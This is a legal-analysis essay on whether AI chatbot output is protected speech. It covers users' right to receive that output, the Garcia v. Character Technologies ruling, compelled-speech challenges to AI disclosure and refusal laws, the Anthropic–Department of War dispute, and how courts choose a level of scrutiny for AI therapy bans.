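Salib probably understates how much developers shape a model's opinions. Volokh and colleagues point out that developers already train models on written principles and hand-picked examples. If a company deliberately trained its chatbot to defend free trade, an answer favouring free trade would look much like the company's own speech, though an answer about gardening would not. Deciding which answers count as the company's speech would require evidence about each model and perhaps each subject, which is one reason to prefer an argument based on users' rights.

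Despite his title, Salib thinks users have a First Amendment interest in AI outputs, although he thinks the government can override it more easily than a human speaker's rights. He offers two ways to classify outputs, and users have this interest under either. A court could treat a chatbot like Mandel, as a speaker without rights whom Americans still have some right to hear, or it could treat the output as a tool for speaking, like a loudspeaker.

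Salib also disagrees with the law professors Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik, whose view would leave users with no right to receive AI outputs. They hold that outputs are not speech because a model only produces text that statistically resembles its training data, with no ideas or creativity involved. Salib replies that protesters chanting a familiar slogan are not being creative either. He thinks it hardly matters whether a machine can "really" speak, because a chatbot's output can contain a scientific hypothesis or a political claim, and a reader can benefit from it just as she would from a foreign professor's.

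Salib agrees with Volokh and colleagues that users have a protected interest in AI output, but they disagree about how strong that interest is, and so about what level of scrutiny applies.

### Speech without any speaker

Atkinson and colleagues (one business school teacher and two AI researchers) go further, arguing that First Amendment protection depends on intent. In Tinker v. Des Moines (1969), the First Amendment protected students who wore black armbands to protest the Vietnam War, but it does not protect scraps of the same cloth on a factory floor, because nobody means those scraps to convey anything.

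One argument against a right to receive AI output is that nobody means anything by a chatbot's answer. The developer did not intend that particular answer, and Google tells users that suggestions from its Gemini model do not represent Google's views. The model has no intentions. On this view, users have no speech to receive because nobody is speaking. Finding meaning in an answer does not make it speech, just as a city can remove a rock from a park even if a visitor finds the meaning of life in its shape.

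The rock is a poor comparison because its only content is what visitors imagine, which varies from one visitor to the next. If you ask a chatbot how a bill becomes law, it replies in English that different readers will understand in roughly the same way. Volokh and colleagues make a similar point about the patterns people see in clouds. Developers design language models to produce text that people can understand, then train them further to produce more of some kinds of text and less of others.

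Doorbells and smoke detectors, which Atkinson and colleagues also mention, are better examples because they convey something everybody understands, yet the government can regulate them without any free speech problem. Being informative is therefore not enough to make output protected speech. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) suggests distinguishing output that conveys ideas, such as AI-generated posts, artwork and reviews, from output that only helps people do things, such as car alarms and GPS directions. This distinction is blurry and may exclude Sunstein's Magic Eight Ball, but it would protect nearly everything people discuss with a companion chatbot.

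Atkinson and colleagues argued that protecting AI output would add little to the marketplace of ideas because models could not make significant innovations or persuade anyone. Current models can do both. The argument from intent does not depend on what models can do, but its defenders now have to explain why readers should lose access to new and persuasive ideas because nobody intended them.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, accept that the Supreme Court has protected foreign propaganda for its readers' sake, but argue that a listener's right depends on there being speech to listen to. In their view, text from a model does not become speech just because someone reads it, any more than the crash of a falling tree becomes speech because someone hears it.

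They are right that having an audience is not enough to make something speech. But Volokh and colleagues rely on the listener's interest in "meaningful communication", so their argument does not extend to a falling tree, which communicates nothing.

Mark and Scher's argument would still protect much AI output. They treat a model as a tool that people use to amplify their own speech, and they doubt that a court would withhold protection because the tool produced something its user did not expect. This reasoning would cover the novelist, who is using the model to write a book. It fits less well when the user has no message to amplify, as when a voter asks what a new tax would cost her.

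### A ban on criticising the governor

One test of these theories is how they treat a law that almost nobody would defend, such as a state ban on AI systems criticising the governor. Under Volokh and colleagues' theory, the ban would clearly violate voters' rights because it would keep them from hearing arguments they might find persuasive.

Under Salib's first model, in which users listen to a speaker without rights, the state needs a justification that is "bona fide, non-pretextual, and legitimate". Protecting the governor from criticism would not qualify, so a competent state lawyer would argue instead that chatbots invent facts about officials and mislead voters. In Mandel, the main precedent for the model, the Court accepted the government's stated reason without examining whether it was the real one. A judge could reject the state's reason as a pretext and strike down the ban, but only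 by scrutinizing that reason more closely than the Mandel majority scrutinized the Attorney General's.

Salib's other model, which treats AI output as a tool for speaking, is better suited to the ban. Under that model, the state needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a law that applies only to criticism of one official would almost certainly fail that test.

The theory that AI output is nobody's speech does worst. Atkinson and colleagues would still apply a weak form of intermediate scrutiny to laws that stifle what people are likely to say later, because under rational basis review the government could too easily invent a reason for the law. That would probably protect a columnist who wanted help with an article attacking the governor, but a voter who only wanted to read about the governor's record would have no right to the answer. The state could let chatbots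 write attacks for publication while forbidding them to give voters the same criticisms in private, which would be a strange result for a free speech doctrine.

They could not consistently reply that any voter may later repeat what she reads. Almost every restriction on output would then affect somebody's later speech, and they explicitly reject a rule that broad because it would let anyone sue over any government action that disrupted their speech. Mark and Scher's amplified-speech theory has a similar problem with the voter who only reads.

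It is hard to explain what is wrong with the ban without mentioning the people who would have read the criticism. This, rather than the analogy with dead authors, is the best reason to think that users have a right to receive AI output.

The listener's argument does not cover everything a model produces. For example, a command that an AI agent sends to an airline's booking system has no human reader. Volokh and colleagues add that output built into personalised advertising might get only the weaker protection given to advertisements. They also think some disclosure rules may be constitutional, since giving listeners more information is consistent with a right that exists for their benefit.

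### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court in Florida faced the coverage question in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at fourteen after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a suicide.

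The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* describes two of its arguments. The first was that courts have often dismissed negligence and product liability claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The second was that a victory for Garcia would violate other users' right to receive speech, partly because she wanted an order that would fundamentally change how the chatbots worked. The company also compared its chatbots to software-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

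On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She dismissed one, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the conduct Garcia alleged was not outrageous enough to meet the legal standard, as Reason reported. She also made two First Amendment rulings, one for each side.

The company won the first issue, third-party standing. Normally a party can assert only its own rights, but courts often let a business assert its customers' rights. In Craig v. Boren (1976), a beer seller challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at eighteen but made men wait until twenty-one, and she won by asserting her male customers' right to equal treatment. Conway similarly found that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, including a right to receive the chatbots' "speech", as the Free Speech Center reported.

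The company lost on the second point. It had listed other media that courts protect, such as video games, but Conway wrote, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that her decision depended on how the chatbots resembled those media, not merely whether they did. The company had not explained why a language model's words were speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that they were.

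The two rulings are consistent because they address different questions. Conway found that the company had third-party standing, so it could argue on its users' behalf. But the argument's success depends on coverage, and Conway found the argument on that point incomplete.

She did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, although some summaries, including the title of the Akin Gump article, suggest that she did. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the claims could succeed. The company could have later presented evidence about how its model selects words and how people use its output.

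### Barrett's question

Conway drew on a short opinion by Justice Barrett in Moody v. NetChoice, the 2024 case about how social media platforms moderate posts. Barrett agreed with the majority that a platform can express itself through an algorithm, at least when people decide what it should carry and the algorithm applies their decisions. Writing only for herself, she then asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model works out which posts are hateful. She had similar doubts about feeds that simply show each user whatever the algorithm predicts he will like, but she did not answer either question.

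Davila (2026) wrote in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* that feeds now favour content similar to what a user has already seen, and that generative AI and machine learning have changed how platforms operate.

A chatbot's reply reflects even less human choice than a deleted post, since nobody at the company picks its words and often nobody there picks its subject. Barrett's question is therefore a serious problem for a company that claims a chatbot's output as its own expression. But she was asking about a platform's rights as an editor. The posts on Facebook were human speech regardless of what tool sorted them, so she had no reason to consider whether people have a right to read what a machine wrote. Her opinion is little help in assessing the users' rights that Conway had just allowed the company to assert.

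### The settlement and the next case

Free speech advocates disliked the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called it unfortunate, and TechFreedom's 2026 paper begins with Conway's doubts but argues that the First Amendment does protect AI. A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court usually can't appeal until the case ends, so the company asked for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported the request, arguing that early decisions about a new medium shape later law.

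The parties then settled on confidential terms, before an appeals court had decided whether the output was speech. Conway's order does not bind other courts, but other judges may find it persuasive, and plaintiffs will cite it.

Garcia was an awkward case for deciding what users have a right to receive, because the company was asserting its users' rights against the mother of a child who had used its product and died. The mother asked senators to establish that companies cannot use free speech as a defence when their AI products exploit children. Congress could make companies liable for what their chatbots tell children, but it cannot narrow the First Amendment by statute, so the courts would still have to decide whether the output was speech.

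A suit over California's SB 243 would raise the question more cleanly. A chatbot company suing the state could cite Conway's standing ruling and assert the rights of the novelist and its other adult users. It would still need the explanation that Conway found missing. The novelist's plan to use the diary in her own book should help more with this than a comparison with video games, because even a judge who doubts that a machine can speak would have a human author to protect.

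## Whether an order to refuse compels speech

A chatbot company that sued California could add a claim of its own, that SB 243 compels it to speak. The novelist asked for a diary and got a crisis line number, so the company had to withhold one piece of text and display another. It is easy to run such orders together, and there is a further kind that SB 243 does not contain:

- An order to stay silent, such as a filter on self-harm content.
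- An order to say something in place of the answer or beside it, such as a warning, a crisis line number or a statement that the user is talking to a machine.
- An order to answer, which would make a company supply output that it has told its model to refuse.

An order that an AI model refuse certain requests mainly restricts speech. A company could argue that the order also compels speech, because the model must display a message such as "I can't help with that" when it declines. But if the statute leaves the wording to the company, a blank screen would comply. The compelled-speech argument is slightly stronger when a company complies by removing material from its training data, because the model may then give a wrong answer under the company's name, though the state still has not chosen the words of that answer.

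Whether an order to refuse is labeled compelled speech rarely matters much. In Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of earlier collections had reached charities. The Court reasoned that freedom of speech covers both what to say and what to leave out, and it treated the required statement as a content-based regulation. A filter on a particular subject is already content-based, so a company would gain little by also calling it compelled speech.

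### From flag salutes to news feeds

West Virginia's schools expelled Jehovah's Witnesses who would not salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. In West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette (1943), the Court held that officials may not force anyone to profess a belief. Wooley v. Maynard (1977) applied the principle to a message nobody would have mistaken for the speaker's own. The Court ruled for George Maynard, who had covered the motto "Live Free or Die" on his New Hampshire licence plates and served fifteen days in jail after refusing to pay the fines. A state defending a chatbot notice will argue that users can tell the message is the state's, but after Wooley that argument does not fully answer a compelled-speech objection.

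Editors have a related right not to carry other people's messages. The Miami Herald had criticised Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature, and a state law entitled him to free space for a reply. In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), the Court struck the law down because editors might stop criticising candidates if they had to print the replies, and because, even if they did not, the law interfered with their job of choosing what goes into a newspaper. Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston (1995) protected the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade who did not want the group marching under its own banner. The organisers had let in nearly everyone else and had no single message, but the Court held that they did not need one.

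Justice Kagan's majority opinion in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) relied on both decisions. She wrote that a platform produces an expressive compilation when it removes or demotes posts under its own rules, even if it leaves most posts alone. Texas could not justify interfering on the ground that it wanted a better balance of views. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

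Suppose Texas ordered every chatbot to answer any lawful question about vaccines, and one company had trained its model to decline such questions. Refusals may be the part of a chatbot's behaviour that best fits Moody. Nobody at the company foresaw most of the model's answers, but people there decided what it should decline, often in a published policy, and the model applies their decision much as Facebook's software applies its rules on hateful posts. The company could therefore have a good claim to refuse even if it failed to show that the model's answers are the company's own speech.

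Texas could respond that many refusals express nothing, since a company may decline medical questions because it fears lawsuits. In Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), the Court let Congress make law schools host military recruiters or lose federal money, because hosting job interviews is not expressive. Judges have also begun to separate a product's design from its editorial choices. In August 2026 a district court held that the addictive design of social media feeds was not protected speech, according to *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* by EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case. But a law that made companies answer questions on one chosen subject would look much less like a rule about design.

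### Zauderer and its reach

The law often requires businesses to state facts on food packets, medicines and loan agreements. The main authority for such requirements is Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). Philip Zauderer, a lawyer, advertised that he would represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they might owe court costs, and the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make him say so. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because consumers value the information, so an advertiser has little interest in withholding accurate facts about what he is selling.

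Under Zauderer, courts uphold a required disclosure if it is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate state interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass this test. If the required statement is not commercial speech, courts apply strict scrutiny by default. The test from Central Hudson (1980), a form of intermediate scrutiny that courts developed for restrictions on advertising, is stricter than Zauderer but less strict than strict scrutiny.

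Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe two disputes about the scope of the Zauderer test. One is whether it covers only disclosures that prevent deception, as in Zauderer itself. The narrower reading is a minority view, and courts have applied the test to country-of-origin labels on meat and warnings about cigarettes and sugar. The other is over what counts as uncontroversial.

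NIFLA v. Becerra (2018) made the second dispute much more important. California required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap abortions. The Supreme Court held that Zauderer did not apply, because the notice was about the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to state that they were unlicensed. The statement was true, but the Court found the burden unjustified. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement beside it, in as many as thirteen languages.

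Since then, appeals judges in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, have disagreed about how far the exception extends. In 2019 a panel upheld a warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose the user to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Later panels rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are informally separating disclosures that explain how a product works from those that suggest it is harmful. That distinction predicts the results in the recent technology cases fairly well, though it is not a rule of law.

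### Training data and safety plans

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources and size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. In December 2025 xAI sued, arguing that the law compelled its speech and was also an attempt to influence its models' viewpoints by exposing their training data.

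Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they give people information for choosing between models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He rejected the viewpoint argument because the language about biased data came from a supporter of the bill, and nothing in the statute regulated output.

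Bernal was inclined to think that the summaries met Zauderer's requirements, and xAI had named Zauderer as the appropriate standard. He applied the stricter Central Hudson test anyway because the Supreme Court had rarely applied Zauderer outside misleading advertising. Under Central Hudson, he found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but not a likelihood. xAI might still show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law requires more than necessary.

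The case has since gone to the Ninth Circuit. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the judges heard argument on November 18, 2026 and had not published a decision by November 28. The disclosure duty remains in force, and Bernal has paused the proceedings in his court. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is a fair one because AB 2013's list of twelve topics is not exhaustive.

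A broad win for xAI could also endanger California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and RAISE imposes similar duties.

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 suggest which parts of these laws are most vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge. The court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech, racism and misinformation, but it suggested the state could require them to disclose policies they already had. It also blocked a requirement that online services report on the risk that children would see harmful content, because they would have to give opinions about what was harmful.

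A duty to publish an existing safety framework resembles the disclosure of existing policies, so it should be fairly safe from challenge. A duty to assess the risk of catastrophe is easier to attack because it requires judgement. California can answer that developers would be judging what their own product can do, such as helping someone build a weapon, and would not have to say which opinions are dangerous. That distinction seems sound. The state may find it harder to show that the reports are commercial speech. A hospital buying an AI system might read a developer's safety framework, but the main readers are probably regulators, researchers and journalists. If the reports are not commercial speech, the state cannot use Zauderer or Central Hudson to defend the duties.

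### Notices and warning labels

The notices in chatbot laws differ in the same way. A statement that the user is talking to an AI is about as factual as a disclosure can be. It also corrects a mistake that some users make, so it should satisfy even judges who would limit Zauderer to preventing deception. One line on the screen is also much less burdensome than the notice in NIFLA, which was required in thirteen languages.

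The crisis line number is harder to classify. It is accurate and almost nobody objects to it, but it advertises someone else's service, which was one of the problems in NIFLA. However, the Court said in that case that it was not questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible. Even a judge who did not apply Zauderer would probably uphold a requirement to show the number to a user in danger, given the state's interest in preventing suicide. That interest is weaker when the user is writing fiction, but the burden on the company is very small.

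SB 243 also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This is a judgement about the product, and lawsuits over social media are the best guide to how courts may treat it. Minnesota passed a law in 2025 that makes platforms show a mental health warning whenever a user signs in. In its amended complaint, NetChoice (2026), the trade group for social media companies, objects that the warning stays until the user leaves or acknowledges the potential for harm, and that nobody can turn it off permanently.

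Minnesota's *Brief in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) accepts that the law is content-based but argues that the label is commercial speech. It says users exchange their data and attention for access, so each sign-in is a new transaction. It also compares the label to the suicide-prevention pamphlets that a Maryland county made gun shops hand out, a requirement the Fourth Circuit upheld in 2024. But if every sign-in is a transaction, a state could call almost any message on the front page of a free website commercial speech. The brief also cites Moody to argue that restrictions on content moderation regulate commercial speech, which is hard to reconcile with a majority opinion that treated curated feeds as expressive. Moody's references to Zauderer concerned a separate duty to explain individual removals.

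The court had not ruled on Minnesota's label by August 12, 2026, when the state again urged the judge to dismiss the case, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026). The law was due to take effect on July 1, but the attorney general said that day that he was not yet enforcing it, according to MPR News (2026).

NetChoice has already won a preliminary ruling against a Colorado requirement that platforms tell minors about the health effects of social media. Judge William Martínez blocked the requirement in November 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025) and expected it to fail strict scrutiny (Mealey's, *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute*, 2025). His ruling does not bind Minnesota's judge, but a state should still expect more difficulty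 defending a mental health warning on chatbots than a requirement that they only identify themselves as AI.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Governments can also press a company to refuse less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied the US Department of War (also called the Department of Defense) under terms that did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department demanded permission for all lawful uses. Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, or to declare the company a supply-chain risk.

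Anthropic would not agree. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation, which is meant to guard against suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes.

On March 26, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction. She based her First Amendment ruling on retaliation, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's contracting position. She also thought the company would probably succeed on its claims that the department had denied it due process and exceeded its statutory powers. The department remained free to stop buying Claude.

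On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend the other designation during the litigation, leaving the merits for later. It weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict, and found that the balance favoured the government.

Neither of these interim rulings decided whether an order to remove refusals compels speech. Retaliation law protected what Anthropic had said about its limits, whereas a compelled speech claim would have had to protect the limits themselves. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic retrain Claude, a court would almost certainly have had to decide the question. Even then, the facts would have been unusual, because a buyer can normally specify what it wants to buy, and much of what a military system produces, such as a command to a drone,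 is not addressed to a reader. A law that forced a consumer chatbot to discuss vaccines would be a far better test of whether refusals are editorial choices.

### What users gain from the speaker's right

The right against compelled speech belongs to the company, and it is of limited use to the novelist. If the company defeated the crisis line requirement, the number would disappear from her screen, but the filter would still block her diary. The company can also choose to comply, and she cannot object on its behalf.

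When a disclosure is accurate, the listener's interest often supports the government. This follows from Zauderer, which gives advertisers little protection against required disclosures because consumers benefit from the facts. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief that applies the same reasoning to AB 2013. The institute argues that AI companies control the information about how their systems work, and that courts should be lenient when reviewing laws that give users accurate information about commercial products. Its argument is persuasive for training data summaries, but much weaker for laws that attach a state's own opinion to a product, because a disputed warning may leave readers no better informed.

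Users may have a claim of their own when they must get past a notice to reach what they want to read. NetChoice argues that Minnesota's label compels speech from users as well as platforms, because users must acknowledge the danger before entering. This requirement is a little like the reply card in Lamont, but it is much less likely to deter anyone, because everyone has to click and the click doesn't reveal to the government what a particular person reads. The state calls the burden incidental and says that NetChoice has no standing to raise users' rights.

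A must-answer law would set the company's interests against the user's. Someone who wanted information about vaccines would benefit from Texas's hypothetical order, but the company would cite Tornillo and Moody to defend withholding that information from her. She could try a competitor, which gives her some protection as long as companies make different choices about what to refuse.

The speaker's right helps users most when a government wants to put its own views into a chatbot's answers. Readers can see a label and discount it, but a sentence that officials have ordered into a reply looks like the rest of the reply. A company that resisted such an order would protect its users from propaganda they could not detect. If the company complied to keep a government contract, users would have to rely on their own right to receive information, which courts have developed almost entirely in cases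 where the government blocked speech.

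## How courts choose the level of scrutiny

A court that agreed with the chatbot company that SB 243's self-harm filter restricts speech would still have to decide how much California must prove. Under strict scrutiny, the state would lose if a less restrictive rule would protect suicidal users about as well. Under intermediate scrutiny, it could win even if a judge could think of a better rule. Courts normally choose between the two by asking four questions:

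1. Does the law regulate speech or conduct? A limit on data centres' electricity use, for example, regulates conduct.
2. Does the law apply because of what the speech is about? If so, it is content-based.
3. If the text of the law is neutral, is the reason for it neutral too? A law also counts as content-based if the government can't justify it without referring to the content of the speech, or adopted it because officials disagreed with a message.
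4. Does the speech fall in an unprotected category, such as fraud or defamation? If so, even a content-based law usually avoids strict scrutiny.

### Signs, prescriptions, cable channels and a draft card

The leading case on content-based laws is Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015). Gilbert, Arizona, let people put up large political signs for months around an election, but signs directing people to an event had to be small and could go up only twelve hours beforehand. A church with no building kept breaking the time limit when it advertised its services. The town had nothing against the church's beliefs, but the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny because the limits depended on a sign's message. Under Reed, a law ordering AI models to refuse any question about suicide is content-based on its face. The legislature's wish to save lives would help it show a compelling interest, but would not lower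 the level of scrutiny.

Under Reed, a rule is not content-based merely because someone must read the speech to apply it. In City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising (2022), the Court held that a city's separate rules for signs advertising something located elsewhere were content-neutral, even though officials had to read a sign to know which rules applied. The decision is little help to a state defending a filter, because a classifier scores a reply for its subject, not for the location of anything it mentions.

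A state might argue that a law requiring AI models to refuse certain requests regulates a product, not speech. Vermont made a similar argument in Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), saying that its law regulated a commodity. Pharmacies were selling records of what each doctor prescribed, and drug companies' sales staff used the records to tailor their pitches. Vermont banned this use unless the doctor consented, but still let researchers have the records. The Court saw a strong argument that the records were speech but did not need to decide, because Vermont had singled out particular users and a particular purpose. It applied what it called heightened scrutiny and struck the law down. If a state singled out one subject for AI models to refuse, a court could likewise apply heightened scrutiny without deciding whether a model's output is speech in every respect.

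Turner Broadcasting v. FCC (1994) is more useful to governments. Congress had required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations so that households without cable would not lose free television. The requirement interfered with the companies' choice of channels, but it applied regardless of what the stations showed. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and in 1997 it upheld the rules by five votes to four. A court could also apply intermediate scrutiny to an AI law that depended on a model's size or its developer's revenue, but not to an order that AI systems refuse to discuss a topic.

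United States v. O'Brien, the draft card case, supplies the test for laws that regulate conduct and happen to affect expression. Such a law is valid if:

- the government has the constitutional power to pass it;
- it furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest is unrelated to suppressing free expression; and
- it restricts expression no more than is essential to further that interest.

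A state that ordered models to refuse questions about suicide could easily show an important interest, but it would struggle to show that the interest is unrelated to expression, because the state is worried about how the words affect the reader. In O'Brien, the government wanted draft cards intact so that it could run the draft, regardless of the message O'Brien meant to send by burning his. When the government's interest concerns the message, courts drop the O'Brien test and apply stricter scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did in Texas v. Johnson (1989) when it held that a flag burner's conviction violated the First Amendment.

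Legislatures cannot avoid scrutiny by declaring a new category of speech unprotected. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the government defended a law against lying about military medals by pointing to old laws against fraud and defamation. The Court would not infer from those laws a general exception for false statements. A statute that forbade chatbots to say anything false would face the same objection. Even within the unprotected categories, the Court has applied strict scrutiny to laws that discriminate by viewpoint.

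### A neutral reason for a ban

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), TikTok and some of its users challenged a federal statute that would bar the app from the United States unless it separated from its Chinese parent company. The Court was not sure that the statute regulated speech, because it directly required only a change of ownership. But TikTok argued that a sale was not feasible within the statute's 270 days, and the government did not dispute this, so the statute effectively banned an app with 170 million American users. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, while Justice Sotomayor would have held that it did.

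The Court then applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the statute. The provisions aimed at TikTok did not mention any subject, and the government's reason for them, keeping China from collecting users' personal data, was unrelated to what people posted. The Court also noted that the challengers could not escape the statute by changing what they said.

That last point is a useful test for AI mandates. A company can comply with a topic ban by changing what its model writes, which is what the legislature wants. A compute threshold, by contrast, covers any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever the model writes. A capability threshold is harder to classify. If a law covers only models that can produce working instructions for a weapon, a developer can avoid it by making the model unable to write them, so the law depends at least partly on content.

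The government's second reason for the TikTok statute was that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw. The challengers argued that this reason was about content and so required strict scrutiny. The Court avoided the issue by finding that Congress would have passed the statute just to protect data. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but was glad that the Court had not endorsed the second reason, writing that one person's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion."

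Courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a federal ban on a Chinese chatbot if the government justified the ban by the chatbot's data collection, but strict scrutiny would be more likely if the justification was its evasive answers about Tiananmen Square. California has no comparable content-neutral reason for requiring a filter on self-harm content.

The level of scrutiny does not always determine the result. The appeals court in the TikTok case assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the statute. But the lower standard made the statute much easier for the Supreme Court to uphold. TikTok had proposed alternatives, including disclosure requirements and limits on data sharing, and the Court held that it did not matter whether one of them would have restricted less speech.

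### Talk therapy

In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder for states to defend a restriction on speech by calling it a regulation of conduct. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking. Colorado forbade counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them support a minor who was exploring an identity or undergoing gender transition. Violators could be fined or lose their licences. Two lower courts had treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct and required only a rational basis.

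The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. In an opinion by Justice Gorsuch, it held that the law, as applied to Chiles, regulated only speech and permitted one view while forbidding another. The Court reached this conclusion even though the law mostly governed conduct in other cases and Colorado called the speech a treatment. It sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, though SCOTUSblog read the opinion as a strong hint that the ban would fail.

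Gorsuch's opinion leaves states two ways to argue that a law restricts speech only incidentally. They can show that the speech is closely connected to some separate unlawful conduct, as an offer to sell contraband is. Or they can show that the law bans conduct regardless of its message, like an ordinance against outdoor fires that happens to prevent someone from burning a flag. California could not easily use either argument against the novelist, because writing a novel about suicide is lawful and the filter blocks her request because of its words.

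Technology companies quickly started citing Chiles. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes RealPage's suit against a New York law that restricts software like its own, which recommends rents to landlords. RealPage argues that laws regulating advice are content-based under Chiles. New York replies that RealPage's advice is part of unlawful price-fixing, whereas Chiles's clients wanted help with something lawful. The court had not ruled by mid-July 2026. If courts accept New York's distinction, the level of scrutiny for a mandated refusal may depend on whether the answer would help the user do something lawful.

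### Bans on AI therapy

Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026 (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026). Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals (Taft, *New Illinois Law Restricts AI Use in Therapy Sessions*). AI services there may not diagnose users or write treatment plans, and a violation can cost up to $10,000 (The Express Tribune, *Illinois bans AI from providing mental health therapy under new law*, 2025). Wellness apps such as the meditation guide Calm remain legal, according to Axios.

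Before the Court decided *Chiles*, AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy* suggested that the case could show how to challenge the Illinois law. A therapy app has a good argument that it only exchanges words with its users, as the counselor in *Chiles* does with her clients, and that Illinois cannot turn those words into conduct by calling them therapy. It can also argue that the law treats conversations differently depending on their purpose, which can make a law content-based under *Reed*.

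But Illinois has two arguments that Colorado lacked. Its law applies whatever view the app's output expresses about the user's problems. And Gorsuch accepted that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications needed to practise, which is roughly what Illinois does by reserving therapy for licensed people. The second argument is weaker for counselling, though, because the first state bill to license counsellors dates only from 1976, according to the opinion.

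Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral health care law would raise "a different and more difficult question". In her view, the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny of content-based laws when there was no realistic possibility that the government was suppressing ideas. The rest of the majority did not adopt this view, but it may be Illinois's best argument for intermediate scrutiny.

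States would therefore be wise to distinguish between three kinds of rule:

- A rule against advertising a chatbot as a licensed therapist is the easiest to defend, because false commercial advertising is unprotected.
- A rule against providing therapy at all is uncertain, for the reasons Kagan gives.
- A rule against particular advice is the most vulnerable. If Colorado barred chatbots from discussing how to change a minor's sexual orientation but let them offer support for it, the law would have the same defect as the one in Chiles.

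Advice about suicide is the hardest example. Daily Journal's *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken* asks whether a state could still bar therapists from advising patients to kill themselves, since such a law would restrict a viewpoint. Connecticut's rule against chatbot output that encourages suicide raises the same question.

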